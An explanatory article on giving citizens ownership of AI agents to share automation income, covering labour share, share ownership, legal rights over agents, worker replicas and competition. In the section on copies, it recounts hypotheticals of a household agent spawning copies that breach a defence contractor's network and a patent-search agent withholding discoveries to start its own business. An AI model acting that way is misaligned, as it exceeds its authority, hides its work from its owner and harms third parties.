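# Individual ownership of AI agents as a way to share the income from automation

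## How automation moves income from wages to owners

Individual ownership of AI agents is a proposed way to share the income from automation. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from its user and carries out the steps to reach it with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or accounting software. When an agent does work that a person used to do for pay, the money goes instead to the firm that uses the agent, the company that developed it, or the owner of the computers it runs on. Advocates of individual ownership want every citizen to be among those owners. Some would give each person an agent and the right to its earnings. Others would give each person a regular allotment of computing power, and still others would give company shares, held in a personal account or a public fund. The main alternative is to leave ownership as it is, tax the gains and pay people cash.

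### Labour share and capital share

Economists divide a country's income into the labour share, which workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits, and the capital share, which owners receive as profit, interest and rent. Some income is a mix of the two. A self-employed plumber's income, for example, is partly pay for work and partly a return on a van and tools, so statisticians have to divide it by assumption.

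The labour share also equals pay per hour divided by output per hour, so it falls whenever productivity grows faster than pay. If the labour share starts at 60%, and productivity rises by 3% while pay rises by 1%, the share drops to about 58.8%. Workers in this example still earn more per hour than before, so the labour share can fall without wages falling, though both can fall at the same time.

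Now take a single firm that sells 100 of output a year and, to keep the sums short, buys nothing from other firms. It pays 60 in wages and its owners get the other 40. It then replaces most of its staff with agents and its wage bill drops to 10. The remaining 50 can go to four places. The firm can keep it as profit. It can go to pay for compute, meaning the computing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, on which AI models run. It can go to the AI developer as a licence fee. Or customers can keep it, if prices fall. (In practice developers often fold compute and licence into one price per token, the small unit of text by which they meter AI use.)

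| | Sales | Wages | Compute | Licence fees | Profit | Saved by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| The firm keeps the gain | 100 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80 | 0 |
| AI suppliers keep the gain | 100 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| Customers keep the gain | 60 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The firm keeps the gain if it has cheap agents and its competitors don't. Its suppliers get the gain if only one or two companies sell a good enough agent and can charge nearly what the old staff cost. Customers get it if every firm in the trade can buy the same cheap agents and the firms undercut one another. Lower prices help people in proportion to what they buy, so they do little for someone who has just lost a salary.

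The table leaves out two things that matter for a whole country. The first is that some compute and licence payments become wages, because chip makers, power stations and AI developers employ people too. If a fifth of that money goes to wages, labour gets 20 of the 100 instead of 10 in the row where AI suppliers keep the gain. The more important omission is that the dismissed staff may find other work. If they all find jobs at their old total pay of 50, with employers who make no profit on them, total wages return to 60 but total output rises to 150. The labour share then falls by a third, from 60% to 40%, even though nobody has lost any pay.

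### Who owns shares now

Much of the profit in the table would reach households through shares, and in the United States a small minority holds most of them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates these holdings each quarter in its Distributional Financial Accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 50.9% of the company and mutual fund shares in those accounts, worth nearly $33 trillion, and the bottom half held 0.6% (International Business Times, *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs*, 2026). The top 10% held 88% and the next 40% held 11% (Liverance, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*, 2026).

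The total is roughly $65 trillion, of which the bottom half of households holds about $390 billion. That is a little under $6,000 for each of some 67 million households. The average for the top 1% is around $25 million.

These figures leave out pensions and retirement accounts, which matter a great deal to middle-income Americans. Ownership remains concentrated when retirement accounts are included, though the top tenth's share falls to about 82%, according to a calculation that Liverance reports from the Fed's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances. The same survey found that 56% of families owned some stock in 2025, down from 58% in 2022, and only 19% owned individual company shares directly. A few very large portfolios raised the mean holding among these direct owners to $524,300, while the median was $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*).

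Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 17.2% of these shares in 1989, 21.2% at a peak in 2002 and 11.6% at the start of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The trend for the bottom half is less clear. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve put its share at 1.1% for the first quarter, and in September it put the share at 0.6% for the second. The drop probably comes from a revision to the data rather than from households selling half their shares in three months. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the quarterly numbers are based on a survey conducted every three years, with forecasts for each quarter after the latest survey.

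If capital's share of income rises and ownership doesn't change, about $88 of every extra $100 that households receive through these shares goes to the richest tenth and 60 cents to the bottom half. Capital income also flows through private businesses, rented property and foreign investors, so these figures are a guide rather than a forecast. This concentration of ownership explains why people who expect automation to raise capital's share care so much about who owns the capital.

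### The evidence on jobs and the labour share

It is much less certain whether AI has started to move income this way. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports no evidence of widespread labour market disruption attributable to AI as of July 2026. Particular trades could shrink without the disruption being widespread. The briefing adds that AI had not yet reached its projected long-term capacity, so the absence of mass job losses by mid-2026 is weak evidence about what happens later. Job counts are also the wrong measure of the labour share, because a firm that stops hiring and holds pay flat while its sales grow lowers that share without dismissing anyone.

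Advocates of wider ownership often start from the decline in the labour share, the share of national income that goes to pay and benefits, which began before AI agents existed. According to Freeman (2015), in *Who owns the robots rules the world*, the labour share fell in 26 of 30 OECD countries between 1990 and 2009, including the United States, Germany, Japan, the UK and France. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found a bigger fall than the Department of Commerce did. Freeman also lists trade, immigration and weaker unions alongside technology as causes of rising inequality. These figures show that the labour share can change, but not how AI agents will affect it.

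The big US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service cites a projection of close to $600 billion for the United States in 2026. A handful of companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500 index, so anyone with an ordinary index fund already owns part of the industry. But the spending may not lead to profits. Many investors in the British railways of the 1840s and the internet companies of the late 1990s lost heavily even though they were right about the technology. AI can also reduce the value of existing companies. In 2026 investors sold off software companies whose revenue had shrunk because AI systems could now write code. Citizens whose claim on automation consists of shares would also face the risk of such losses.

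### Kelso, Meade and Freeman

The idea of responding to automation by spreading ownership goes back to the 1950s. Louis Kelso, an American lawyer and investment banker, argued that machines were doing a growing share of production, so people who owned only their labour would earn a shrinking share of the income. Rich people buy assets with borrowed money and repay the loan from what the assets earn, and Kelso proposed giving workers the credit to do the same. This led to the employee stock ownership plan, in which a trust borrows to buy the employer's stock on the workers' behalf and the company's earnings pay off the debt.

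James Meade, a British economist who later won a Nobel prize, raised a similar concern in 1964 for a different reason. In a competitive market, wages depend on how much one more worker adds to output, not on output per head. A heavily automated economy could therefore have very high output per head but low wages, because one more worker would add almost nothing. Meade's preferred answer was to spread the ownership of property, and in later work he added public ownership of a large part of the country's capital, with the return paid to everyone as a "social dividend". Unlike Kelso's plan, which reaches people through their employer, the dividend would also reach people without one, which matters if automation leaves fewer people employed.

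The best-known version of the argument is a thought experiment by Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard. He imagines a machine for each worker that can do that worker's job and earn the same pay. A worker who owns the machine keeps the income and gains free time. If somebody else owns it, the owner collects the old wage and the worker has to look for a new job at lower pay. Since the technology is the same in both cases, Freeman concludes that ownership determines whether people gain or lose from it, regardless of how fast the machines improve or which skills they replace.

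Freeman sets out the most serious economic reply in the same paper. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, argued in 1965 that in a full-employment economy the gains from new technology go to whichever input is harder to expand. Investors build more machines until the return drops back to normal, but the supply of workers can't be expanded this way, so wages rise. The long-run record fits Simon's argument well, since the return on capital has been roughly constant while real wages have risen. Freeman answers that Simon treated all workers as alike and ignored who owned the machines. Simon's result also depends on people staying scarce and necessary. Agents make that harder to assume, because if an agent can do a whole job, adding agents is much the same as adding workers, and labour is no longer the input that is hard to expand.

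The thought experiment assumes that the machine keeps earning the old wage, but the price of the work should fall once everyone in the trade has such a machine. How much an owner would then earn is a separate question. Freeman's example in 2015 was the online video course, which was expected to replace university lecturers soon but has not done so.

Freeman preferred ownership to taxes and transfers mainly on political grounds: unions were weak, populations were ageing, and indebted European governments were cutting benefits. That was a judgement about the austerity years, and a reader who expects governments to be more generous can accept the thought experiment and still choose cash transfers. Freeman first favoured employee ownership, but Freeman (2018), in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, also called for citizens to hold stakes through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign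 wealth funds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once proposed a basic income and has since moved towards "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", according to Gardels, in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*.

### Proposals in order of control

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest sorting schemes for sharing the income from automation by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces it. They set aside how the state raises the money and how much. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI, including robots, that could take over many people's jobs.

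Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, gives citizens very little power over firms. They can only vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms that do business in the country. A public wealth fund, which holds assets for the whole population, gives them somewhat more, since the state can also act as a shareholder and collect dividends even from a firm that has moved abroad. Universal basic capital gives them more still, because each citizen holds income-earning assets, usually shares, in their own name, and receives the dividends and casts the votes directly.

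Trammell and Ho add an extreme at either end. They put philanthropy below basic income, but know of nobody who proposes relying on robot owners to keep giving money away. They put universal basic capital with "kill switches" above ordinary universal basic capital. Each citizen would own particular machines and have a device to redirect them, shut them down or even destroy them. This is meant to replace the strike, since people without jobs would have no labour to withhold.

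The order has exceptions, as they acknowledge. A democratic fund that votes one large block of shares might give citizens more influence over a company than millions of tiny holdings whose owners never vote, and shares in a personal account may carry no vote. The order also doesn't reflect the size of the payment. A generous basic income could easily be worth more to its recipients than a small portfolio with full voting rights, and they could use the cash to buy shares.

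The list leaves out two newer kinds of claim, owned agents and compute endowments. An owned agent is one whose earnings, use and direction belong by right to a particular person. It resembles the kill-switch end of the order, because the owner can direct or stop it. But the owner would usually depend on a developer for the model and on a data centre for the computing, and either could raise its price or cut off the service. A compute endowment is a regular allotment of compute or tokens to each person, to use, sell or give away. Its holder decides what the computing does but has no say in the company that supplies it.

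Each claim draws on different columns of the table above. Shares in the firm that uses the agents pay out of that firm's profit, and shares in an AI developer pay out of licence fees. A fund that owns the whole market collects from both and from the data centres. The value of a compute endowment rises and falls with the price of compute, so it is higher when compute is scarce. An owned agent earns its fee minus the cost of compute and the licence, which leaves nothing in the row where AI suppliers keep the gain.

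## What it means to own an AI agent

Lawyers usually treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights, and different people can hold different ones over the same thing. A landlord can sell a flat but can't move in while a tenant has a lease. The five rights that matter most for an AI agent are the rights to use it, keep the income from its work, direct what it does, exclude other people from it, and sell it. The owner may also be liable for harm it causes. To own an agent, a person needs only the rights to use it, keep its income and direct it, as long as nobody else can end those rights at will. But much of the agent's value depends on the rights to exclude others and to sell it.

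It is less obvious what these rights apply to, because an agent has several parts: the model, the computers it runs on, the software that connects it to tools, its memory and instructions, and the accounts it uses to send email or take payment. A bookkeeper with an agent might own the instructions and the client list, rent the computers, and have only a licence to use the model. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds that even a "single" agent is often a group of running copies based on several models.

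Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, points out that American law requires natural persons at the top of chains of ownership, so an agent can't own its earnings, which belong to the people or companies behind it. Someone might get around this by forming a limited liability company, binding it by agreement to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resigning as its only member. The model US statute allows such a company 90 days without members, and Fagan thinks it's unclear whether the company would have to close after that.

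The table applies the five rights, and liability, to four arrangements that people might call owning an agent.

| | Use | Income | Direction | Excluding others | Sale | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model on one's own hardware | Indefinite | All, minus running costs | Full | Only from one's own copy | The hardware and the business around it | Mostly the owner's |
| Subscription to a hosted agent | While the provider allows it | Usually all, minus the fee | Within the provider's rules | Only from one's own account | Usually barred | Mostly the customer's |
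| Replica of a worker, licensed to clients | Set by contract | A licence fee | Shared with the client | Depends on contract and on likeness law | Possible, but awkward | Set by contract |
| Tradable share in an agent's revenue | None | A fraction, if enforceable | Usually none | None | Yes | Usually limited to the price paid |

### Downloading a model

A person who runs an open-weight model at home comes closest to owning an agent outright. The weights are the trained numbers that make a model work, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. The developer keeps the copyright and may attach conditions to the licence, but it can't switch the copy off, raise its price or change its behaviour. The owner can't exclude others, however, since everyone else can download the same model. If an owner earns more than the neighbours do, the difference will come from something other than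 the model, such as better instructions or loyal clients.

Downloadable, or open-weight, models are somewhat worse than the best closed ones, which only their developers can run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's test score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on an index for comparing models over time, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

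The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. As Raschka notes, companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released. A few months' lag probably matters little to someone whose agent sorts invoices, but more in work where clients pay for the best result, such as competitive software development.

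Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the model would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, about the total on 47 top-end consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Few households will buy that much hardware. The rest could run a smaller, weaker model or put the large one on a rented server. Owners who rent would depend on the price of compute, but not on any one company, because they could move the same weights to another data centre.

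### Subscribing to a hosted agent

Most people who use agents subscribe to one that runs on the provider's computers. This can resemble ownership day to day, because the subscriber sets the agent's tasks and, under the usual terms, keeps the output and whatever clients pay for it. But the provider can change the price, the rules or the model.

OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, though they had no right to insist on it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of models it retires, as Arbel and colleagues mention, but preserving a model's weights doesn't let customers keep running it. Someone whose income depends on a withdrawn model might be entitled to a refund of the month's fee.

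Contracts or legislation could narrow this gap. Businesses that buy ordinary software sometimes insist on escrow, where a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier fails. An equivalent for agents might require suppliers to give long notice before withdrawing a model and to let customers take their agent's memory and instructions elsewhere. Customers could then keep the agent in some form, though it might do the same job worse on a different model.

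### Agents trained on a worker's own skills

A worker's records can now become part of an agent through skill distillation, which *CounterPersona* (2026) defines as extracting workflows, decision rules and habits of judgement into reusable files. An agent can load these files without anyone retraining a model. The best-known tool takes in a colleague's documents, emails, chats and review comments, and writes one file on how the person works and another on how they communicate. According to *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026), users of the tool can correct the result, install it in different agents and go back to an earlier version.

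Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, built the first version in four hours and released it in March 2026. *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that staff at a gaming media company in Shandong exchanged messages with an AI clone of a man who had resigned, made with his consent. The clone answered routine questions, organised spreadsheets and sent calendar invitations, though a source at the company said it wasn't as clever as he was.

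In that case the company has nearly all the rights of an owner. It uses and directs the clone and keeps any savings on wages. Deng Xiaoxian, a Chinese product manager, objected that tools like this turn people into skill files, take their jobs and keep them working for the company forever without pay.

A worker-owned replica would reverse this. A tax adviser, for example, would keep the files, license the replica to several firms and collect a fee from each. Hollywood actors already have a version of this arrangement. Under their union's 2023 agreement with the studios, a studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica during a production. If it uses the replica in that production, it must generally pay the actor for the days they would have worked in person. But actors have a strong union and recognisable faces, while an accountant's way of checking a ledger is much harder to identify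 in someone else's agent.

Another difficulty is that a client who receives the replica's files can keep them after the licence ends, so the worker would do better to host the replica and sell its answers. Liability is also a problem when a replica makes promises in a real person's name. In an example from *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), colleagues begin to treat a worker's AI twin as the worker herself for routine purposes. If the client gives the twin its daily instructions, it seems unfair to hold the worker fully liable for its mistakes.

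The employer may also claim the replica. In the United States, the employer normally owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their job and can protect its trade secrets, but employees can take their general skill and experience when they leave. A skill file can mix what the employer owns with what the employee can take. For example, an adviser's instinct for a suspicious expense claim may sit next to a list of clients. Fagan discusses an old rule for goods that combine two people's contributions, which gives the whole to whoever supplied the more valuable input. The rule doesn't settle who owns the replica, because the worker supplied the judgement, the employer supplied the records, the computers and the salary, and it isn't clear which contribution is more valuable.

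Fagan also considers an agent that an employee creates on the employer's server and leaves behind. If it later starts a second agent that nobody can trace, the employer probably owns the second one, because only someone inside the firm could have put it there. The employer's claim weakens if the software moves to a public cloud. If there are good records of who made what, the employment contract will usually determine ownership.

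Employers tend to write those contracts, and some are already collecting records of how their staff work. People's Daily reports that some Chinese companies require staff to submit their skills as files. Caixin Global's *When employees leave, their AI clones carry on working* (2026) reports that training an AI replacement has become an implicit part of the job for many workers there. *When workers become ‘skills’* reports that Meta has tracked employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI systems.

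Workers can resist by withholding what they know. Deng wrote a program that strips a skill file of its useful content but keeps it looking professional. When China Daily tried it on an editorial guide, advice to open a feature with a character in a specific scene became a remark that openings can take different forms. This might protect someone's job for a while, but it doesn't give them a replica they can license. For that, they would need a contract or a law that recognises their claim.

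### Shares and crypto tokens

A person can also buy a share of an agent's income without controlling the agent. If a company owns the agent, they can do this through ordinary shares in the company or a revenue-sharing contract. They can sell their right to the income, but they can't use the agent or tell it what to do.

In 2024, crypto platforms began selling something that looked similar. Virtuals Protocol, one of the largest, let people create an agent and issue a billion crypto tokens linked to it. (These are tradable digital units recorded on a blockchain, unrelated to the tokens used to measure AI use.) The plan was to spend an agent's earnings on buying back tokens and destroying them. Holders would then gain through a higher token price instead of a dividend, but only if the agent had customers and the operator kept to the plan.

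For a few months the prices rose whether or not the agents earned much. The platform's own token, VIRTUAL, reached about $5 at the start of January 2025, fell to around 50 cents by April and recovered only part of the loss that year. GOAT, a token created by an anonymous person and promoted by a chatbot called Truth Terminal, had a total value of more than $1 billion in November 2024 and had lost over 90% of that by the following March. GOAT holders had no claim on the chatbot or its earnings and were betting on how much attention it would get.

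The crash shows that people can hold the right to sell, and pay a high price for it, while having almost none of the other rights. Revenue shares in agents may still be workable. A company with audited accounts could sell them under ordinary securities law, and buyers could sue if it kept their share of the revenue.

### Copies, and agents that start other agents

Agents can copy themselves, so an owner may be unable to tell which agent made a decision, a problem that owners of a van or a sewing machine never have. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to do this.

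When an agent has been copied, income is easier to assign than blame. If every copy works through one person's accounts, all the money goes to that person. A copy held by someone else is more damaging. The original still works, but it now competes with an agent that has the same memory and instructions, and the owner can't stop others from using it. This makes the parts that outsiders can't copy, such as a professional licence or a client's trust, more valuable to own than the software.

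The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that if an agent starts another agent unprompted, nobody owns the new one, because no human gave the instruction. Fagan disagrees, and imagines a company, Parent, whose agent searches patent records for gaps between existing inventions. Told to generate profit, the agent withholds some discoveries and starts its own business selling medical software. Fagan would give that business to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. Fagan reasons that owners would invest less in their agents if they lost whatever the agents went on to create.

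Accession can't work if nobody knows who the owner is. Fagan would apply the rule for wild animals to an agent running untraceably in a public cloud, so the first person to gain access and take control of it would become its owner. If capturing the agent costs more than it is worth, the government or a charity could pay a bounty. The aim is partly to stop people from avoiding tax on their agents' earnings by renouncing the agents on paper while still benefiting from their services.

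Under accession, a citizen with one agent would also own the earnings of every agent it starts. This may not extend to subscribers, because Parent both built and ran its agent, while a subscriber only runs one. The developer might argue that its model was the more valuable contribution. Today's terms of service mostly leave the output to the customer, but the provider can rewrite them, so a scheme that relied on owned agents would need to put the customer's right to the output into law.

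### A company for each agent

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to keep track of who is responsible for what AI agents do. AI agents would run it, and people whose names are on record would own it. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Every action would need a digital certificate. The agent in charge would hold the master key and could give other agents narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. Investigators could then trace any action back through the chain of permissions to the company and its owners.

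The proposal is about accountability, but it would also resolve several questions about owning an agent. The agent's earnings would go into the A-corp, which belongs to its owner. The company would continue to exist if a developer withdrew a model, and any number of copies could work for it. The owner could sell the company by recording the change of ownership. The company would still have to rent computing power and license a model, so the proposal would not change the prices suppliers charge.

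Owners would normally lose no more than their stake if the agents did harm. Arbel and colleagues defend this limit partly because people can't foresee everything an agent will do and partly to encourage owners to register. Courts could still make owners pay more if they had ordered the wrongdoing, mixed the company's money with their own, or given the company too little capital. That last exception would matter a great deal if every citizen had an A-corp. Many A-corps would hold a few hundred dollars, far less than a careless agent could cost someone, so either owners would be liable for the rest or victims would go unpaid. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, might solve this, but the premiums would come out of the agent's earnings. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban algorithms from running businesses at all, arguing that criminals would have the most use for them.

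### What OpenAI and CSIS propose

Two proposals from 2026 use the language of broad participation in the AI economy, but both offer more access than ownership. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), addressed to ministers of the G20 countries, calls on governments to put agents "within reach of every person" through schools, libraries, job centres and small-business programmes. New firms would get compute credits and technical help, and people could move their data, context and agent workflows between providers.

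Being able to move between providers would make a subscriber noticeably more secure, since a price rise or a withdrawn model would no longer mean starting again. The rest of the programme mainly widens the right to use agents. OpenAI mentions "pathways to ownership and entrepreneurship" but describes no way for a person to become the legal owner of an agent. People would own the businesses they built with agents but remain customers for the agents, which suits a company that sells subscriptions. This arrangement could still be worth a lot to someone with a good idea and no money to hire staff, but it would do less for someone who has lost a salary and doesn't want to run a business.

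*Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, an essay by Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, goes further towards ownership. Its "AI Homestead", named after the 1862 Homestead Act that gave American settlers title to public land, would give workers equity in federally supported ventures that make enough use of AI. Workers would also get training vouchers, insurance against losing a job to automation, and credentials valid across state lines. Small firms that put AI to productive use would get a tax break now associated with start-ups.

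The essay also says that communities with data centres should have "an ownership stake in the future's productive infrastructure". It proposes a "compute commons" for them. In return for federal permits and support, the big data-centre companies would set aside some capacity for local entrepreneurs, schools and colleges at below-market rates. These users would get a discount, but the town would own no part of the data centre and receive none of its profit, whereas a homesteader could sell the farm or leave it to the children.

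Girishankar's plan for personal data comes closer to addressing the problem of worker replicas. Congress would treat data as an economic asset and let people share in the value created from the data they generate. If that included data generated at work, employees would have a claim on the chats and documents that companies now use to build their replacements. Girishankar does not specify in the essay whether the plan would cover work data or how anyone would set the price.

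## What an owned agent would earn

An agent's owner gets an income only if clients pay more for the work than it costs to do. Freeman imagines a machine that keeps earning the old wage. That is unlikely once everybody can have one, as advocates of individual ownership want.

### Why competition removes the profit

Suppose a task sells at a price p. Each time an agent does the task, its owner pays c for compute and m to the developer as a licence fee, and keeps p − c − m.

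Say a bookkeeper charges $40 to reconcile a small shop's monthly accounts, and an agent can do the same job for $2 of compute and a $1 licence fee. The first person in town with this agent can charge close to $40 and keep about $37. Ten jobs a week would earn the owner about $19,000 a year after those costs.

Then a neighbour gets the same agent and offers the work at $30, which still leaves $27 a job. The first owner has to drop to $29 or lose the clients. Any job that pays more than $3 is better than leaving the agent idle, so the owners keep undercutting one another until the price reaches $3, below which they would lose money. In general, new owners keep entering the trade until p = c + m, and at that price the owner keeps nothing.

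The same pressure works more slowly in other trades because a new bookkeeper needs years of training and a new taxi firm needs cars. An agent is software, so a new competitor only needs another copy. Existing owners can also take on more clients by starting more copies, as long as there is compute to run them, so two or three owners might be enough to push the price down to cost.

Giving everyone an agent would also spread the work thinly. If a town has 10,000 adults and its shops need 500 reconciliations a month, each adult's agent would get one job every 20 months on average. Even at the old margin of $37, each owner would earn only about $22 a year. Lower prices would attract more customers, but an owner who makes nothing on each job doesn't benefit from more jobs.

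A cost of $3 is plausible at current prices. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens its newest models read and $40 for every million they write, down from $10 and $50 for the previous versions. An agent that read 125,000 tokens and wrote 50,000 would cost $3, which covers both compute and licence. The same job would have cost $3.75 before the cut, and in a competitive trade the 75-cent saving goes to the client.

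People in the trade could still earn something. If an owner has to spend six minutes checking each set of accounts, the price must cover that time or nobody would offer the service. But the owner would be earning that money for the work of checking, and would earn the same for checking the output of somebody else's agent.

### Who gets the money instead

The $37 goes to different people depending on what is scarce. The table follows the same $40 task through four situations.

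| | Price | Compute | Licence fee | Agent's owner keeps | Buyer saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one person has the agent | $40 | $2 | $1 | $37 | $0 |
| Many owners, several developers | $3 | $2 | $1 | $0 | $37 |
| Many owners, compute is scarce | $12 | $11 | $1 | $0 | $28 |
| Many owners, only one developer | $39 | $2 | $37 | $0 | $1 |

Buyers do best when compute is plentiful and several developers sell a good enough agent. A shopkeeper then saves $37 a month, whether by using their own agent or by paying $3 to use a stranger's. The saving comes from access to agents at a competitive price, and owning one adds little. Ownership would mainly protect against a supplier who later raised the price or withdrew the model.

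Owners of compute gain when agents can do more work than the data centres can handle. Owners of agents then bid against one another for computing time, and c rises. This could last for years if the supply of chips or electricity is hard to expand.

The next best alternative limits what a developer without competitors can charge. In the table, that alternative is a human bookkeeper at $40. If a free open-weight model could do the job with $5 of compute, the developer could charge only about $3 before the owners switched. Open-weight models can therefore lower fees even for people who never download one.

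In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) describes how the price of an abundant digital good can fall close to zero even if the good is very useful, while a scarce or monopolised input stays expensive. An agent could therefore do a lot of valuable work and earn its owner almost nothing.

### Restrepo's model of wages and compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this reasoning from one trade to the whole economy. Its model assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. For each kind of work, a machine needs a certain amount of compute to do what a person does in an hour.

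Restrepo then argues that a person's work is worth only as much to an employer as the compute that would otherwise do the job, because hiring the person frees that compute. People therefore move to whichever of their skills is most expensive to replicate. If an hour of translation takes ten cents of compute and an hour of childcare takes $25 of compute and energy, a translator who is also good with small children will go into childcare and earn at most $25 an hour.

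This cap doesn't rise as the economy grows. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, and crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work is still done only by people, but it pays less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise it would be cheaper to automate the work.

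Output therefore grows in line with compute while wages level off, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. That share is at most the compute needed to replicate everyone's work, divided by the sum of that amount and the compute the machines have. If the machines had nine times the compute needed to replicate everyone's work, workers would get at most a tenth of the income.

The model starts a long way from that point. Restrepo estimates the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. At the low figure, eight billion brains make 8 × 10²⁴, so computing capacity would have to grow about 8,000-fold just to bring the ceiling on labour's share down to half. These figures are very rough, and a machine may not need a brain's worth of computing to do a bookkeeper's job. But they suggest that the collapse in labour's share depends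 on an enormous expansion of computing capacity as well as on clever software.

Wages also do better in the model than the paper's title suggests. Total wages never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so competing employers have to pay them at least that much. But particular workers can still lose badly, especially if a breakthrough suddenly automates the last thing they were needed for. The total could also fall below its level before AI if the AI economy bids up the price of land or energy that the zone would need, though Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of these too.

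The model implies a bleaker outcome for owned agents. Restrepo treats the software as a recipe that anyone can use, which amounts to setting the licence fee at zero. Nobody earns anything from having an agent, and whatever income doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo mentions two ways to spread that income, neither of which involves giving people agents: a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing out the returns.

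Owning compute may earn less than this suggests. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't subtract the cost of building it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that compute might earn very high returns at first, possibly for a long time, but could earn the same as any other capital once investors have built enough of it. Workers may also keep a larger share of income than Restrepo expects. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption, so that physical tasks such as moving around and handling objects take far more computing than mathematics does. People can then keep some essential physical jobs, and a positive share of income, for a long time.

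### What might keep the price above cost

An owner can earn more if the agent comes with something competitors can't copy, most obviously private data. Suppose a lift repair firm has twenty years of fault records, and an agent with access to them finds the problem on the first visit. If building managers will pay $15 more for this than for the next best agent, the firm can charge $18 for a job that costs $3 and keep the difference. But it could earn about as much by renting the records to other people's agents, so the income comes from the records. Most citizens have nothing comparable. OpenAI acknowledges that advantages in data, distribution, capital and compute could let established firms capture most of the gains from agents.

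Reputation is easier for an individual to build, though it may be losing some of its value. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the job platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' profiles, education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the work most exposed to language models. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

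The change is in the direction the zero-profit argument implies, but it is small. Over three years after ChatGPT's release, reputation and credentials still had more than nine-tenths of their earlier predictive power. Also, the study covers people, and clients may trust an agent's record less because its developer can replace the underlying model overnight.

Laws can also protect an income. A city might allow only licensed brokers to let flats, or a country might require a qualified accountant to sign a company's accounts and take the blame for mistakes. If an accountant charges $50 an hour and needs six minutes to review an agent's work, the review adds $5 to the price of a $3 job, which then sells for $8. The $5 goes to the person with the licence, who may or may not own the agent. This income could also shrink, because an accountant who used to do one set of accounts an hour can now sign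 ten. The trade then needs fewer accountants unless demand grows tenfold, and those who remain may compete on price.

### One agent per person

A government could create an income for owners by limiting the supply of agents' work. Each citizen would get a licence for one agent, and nobody could sell an agent's work without one. If the limit were tight enough, the price of the bookkeeping job might settle at $15 instead of $3. An owner whose agent did ten such jobs a week would make $120 from the extra $12 per job, or $6,240 a year.

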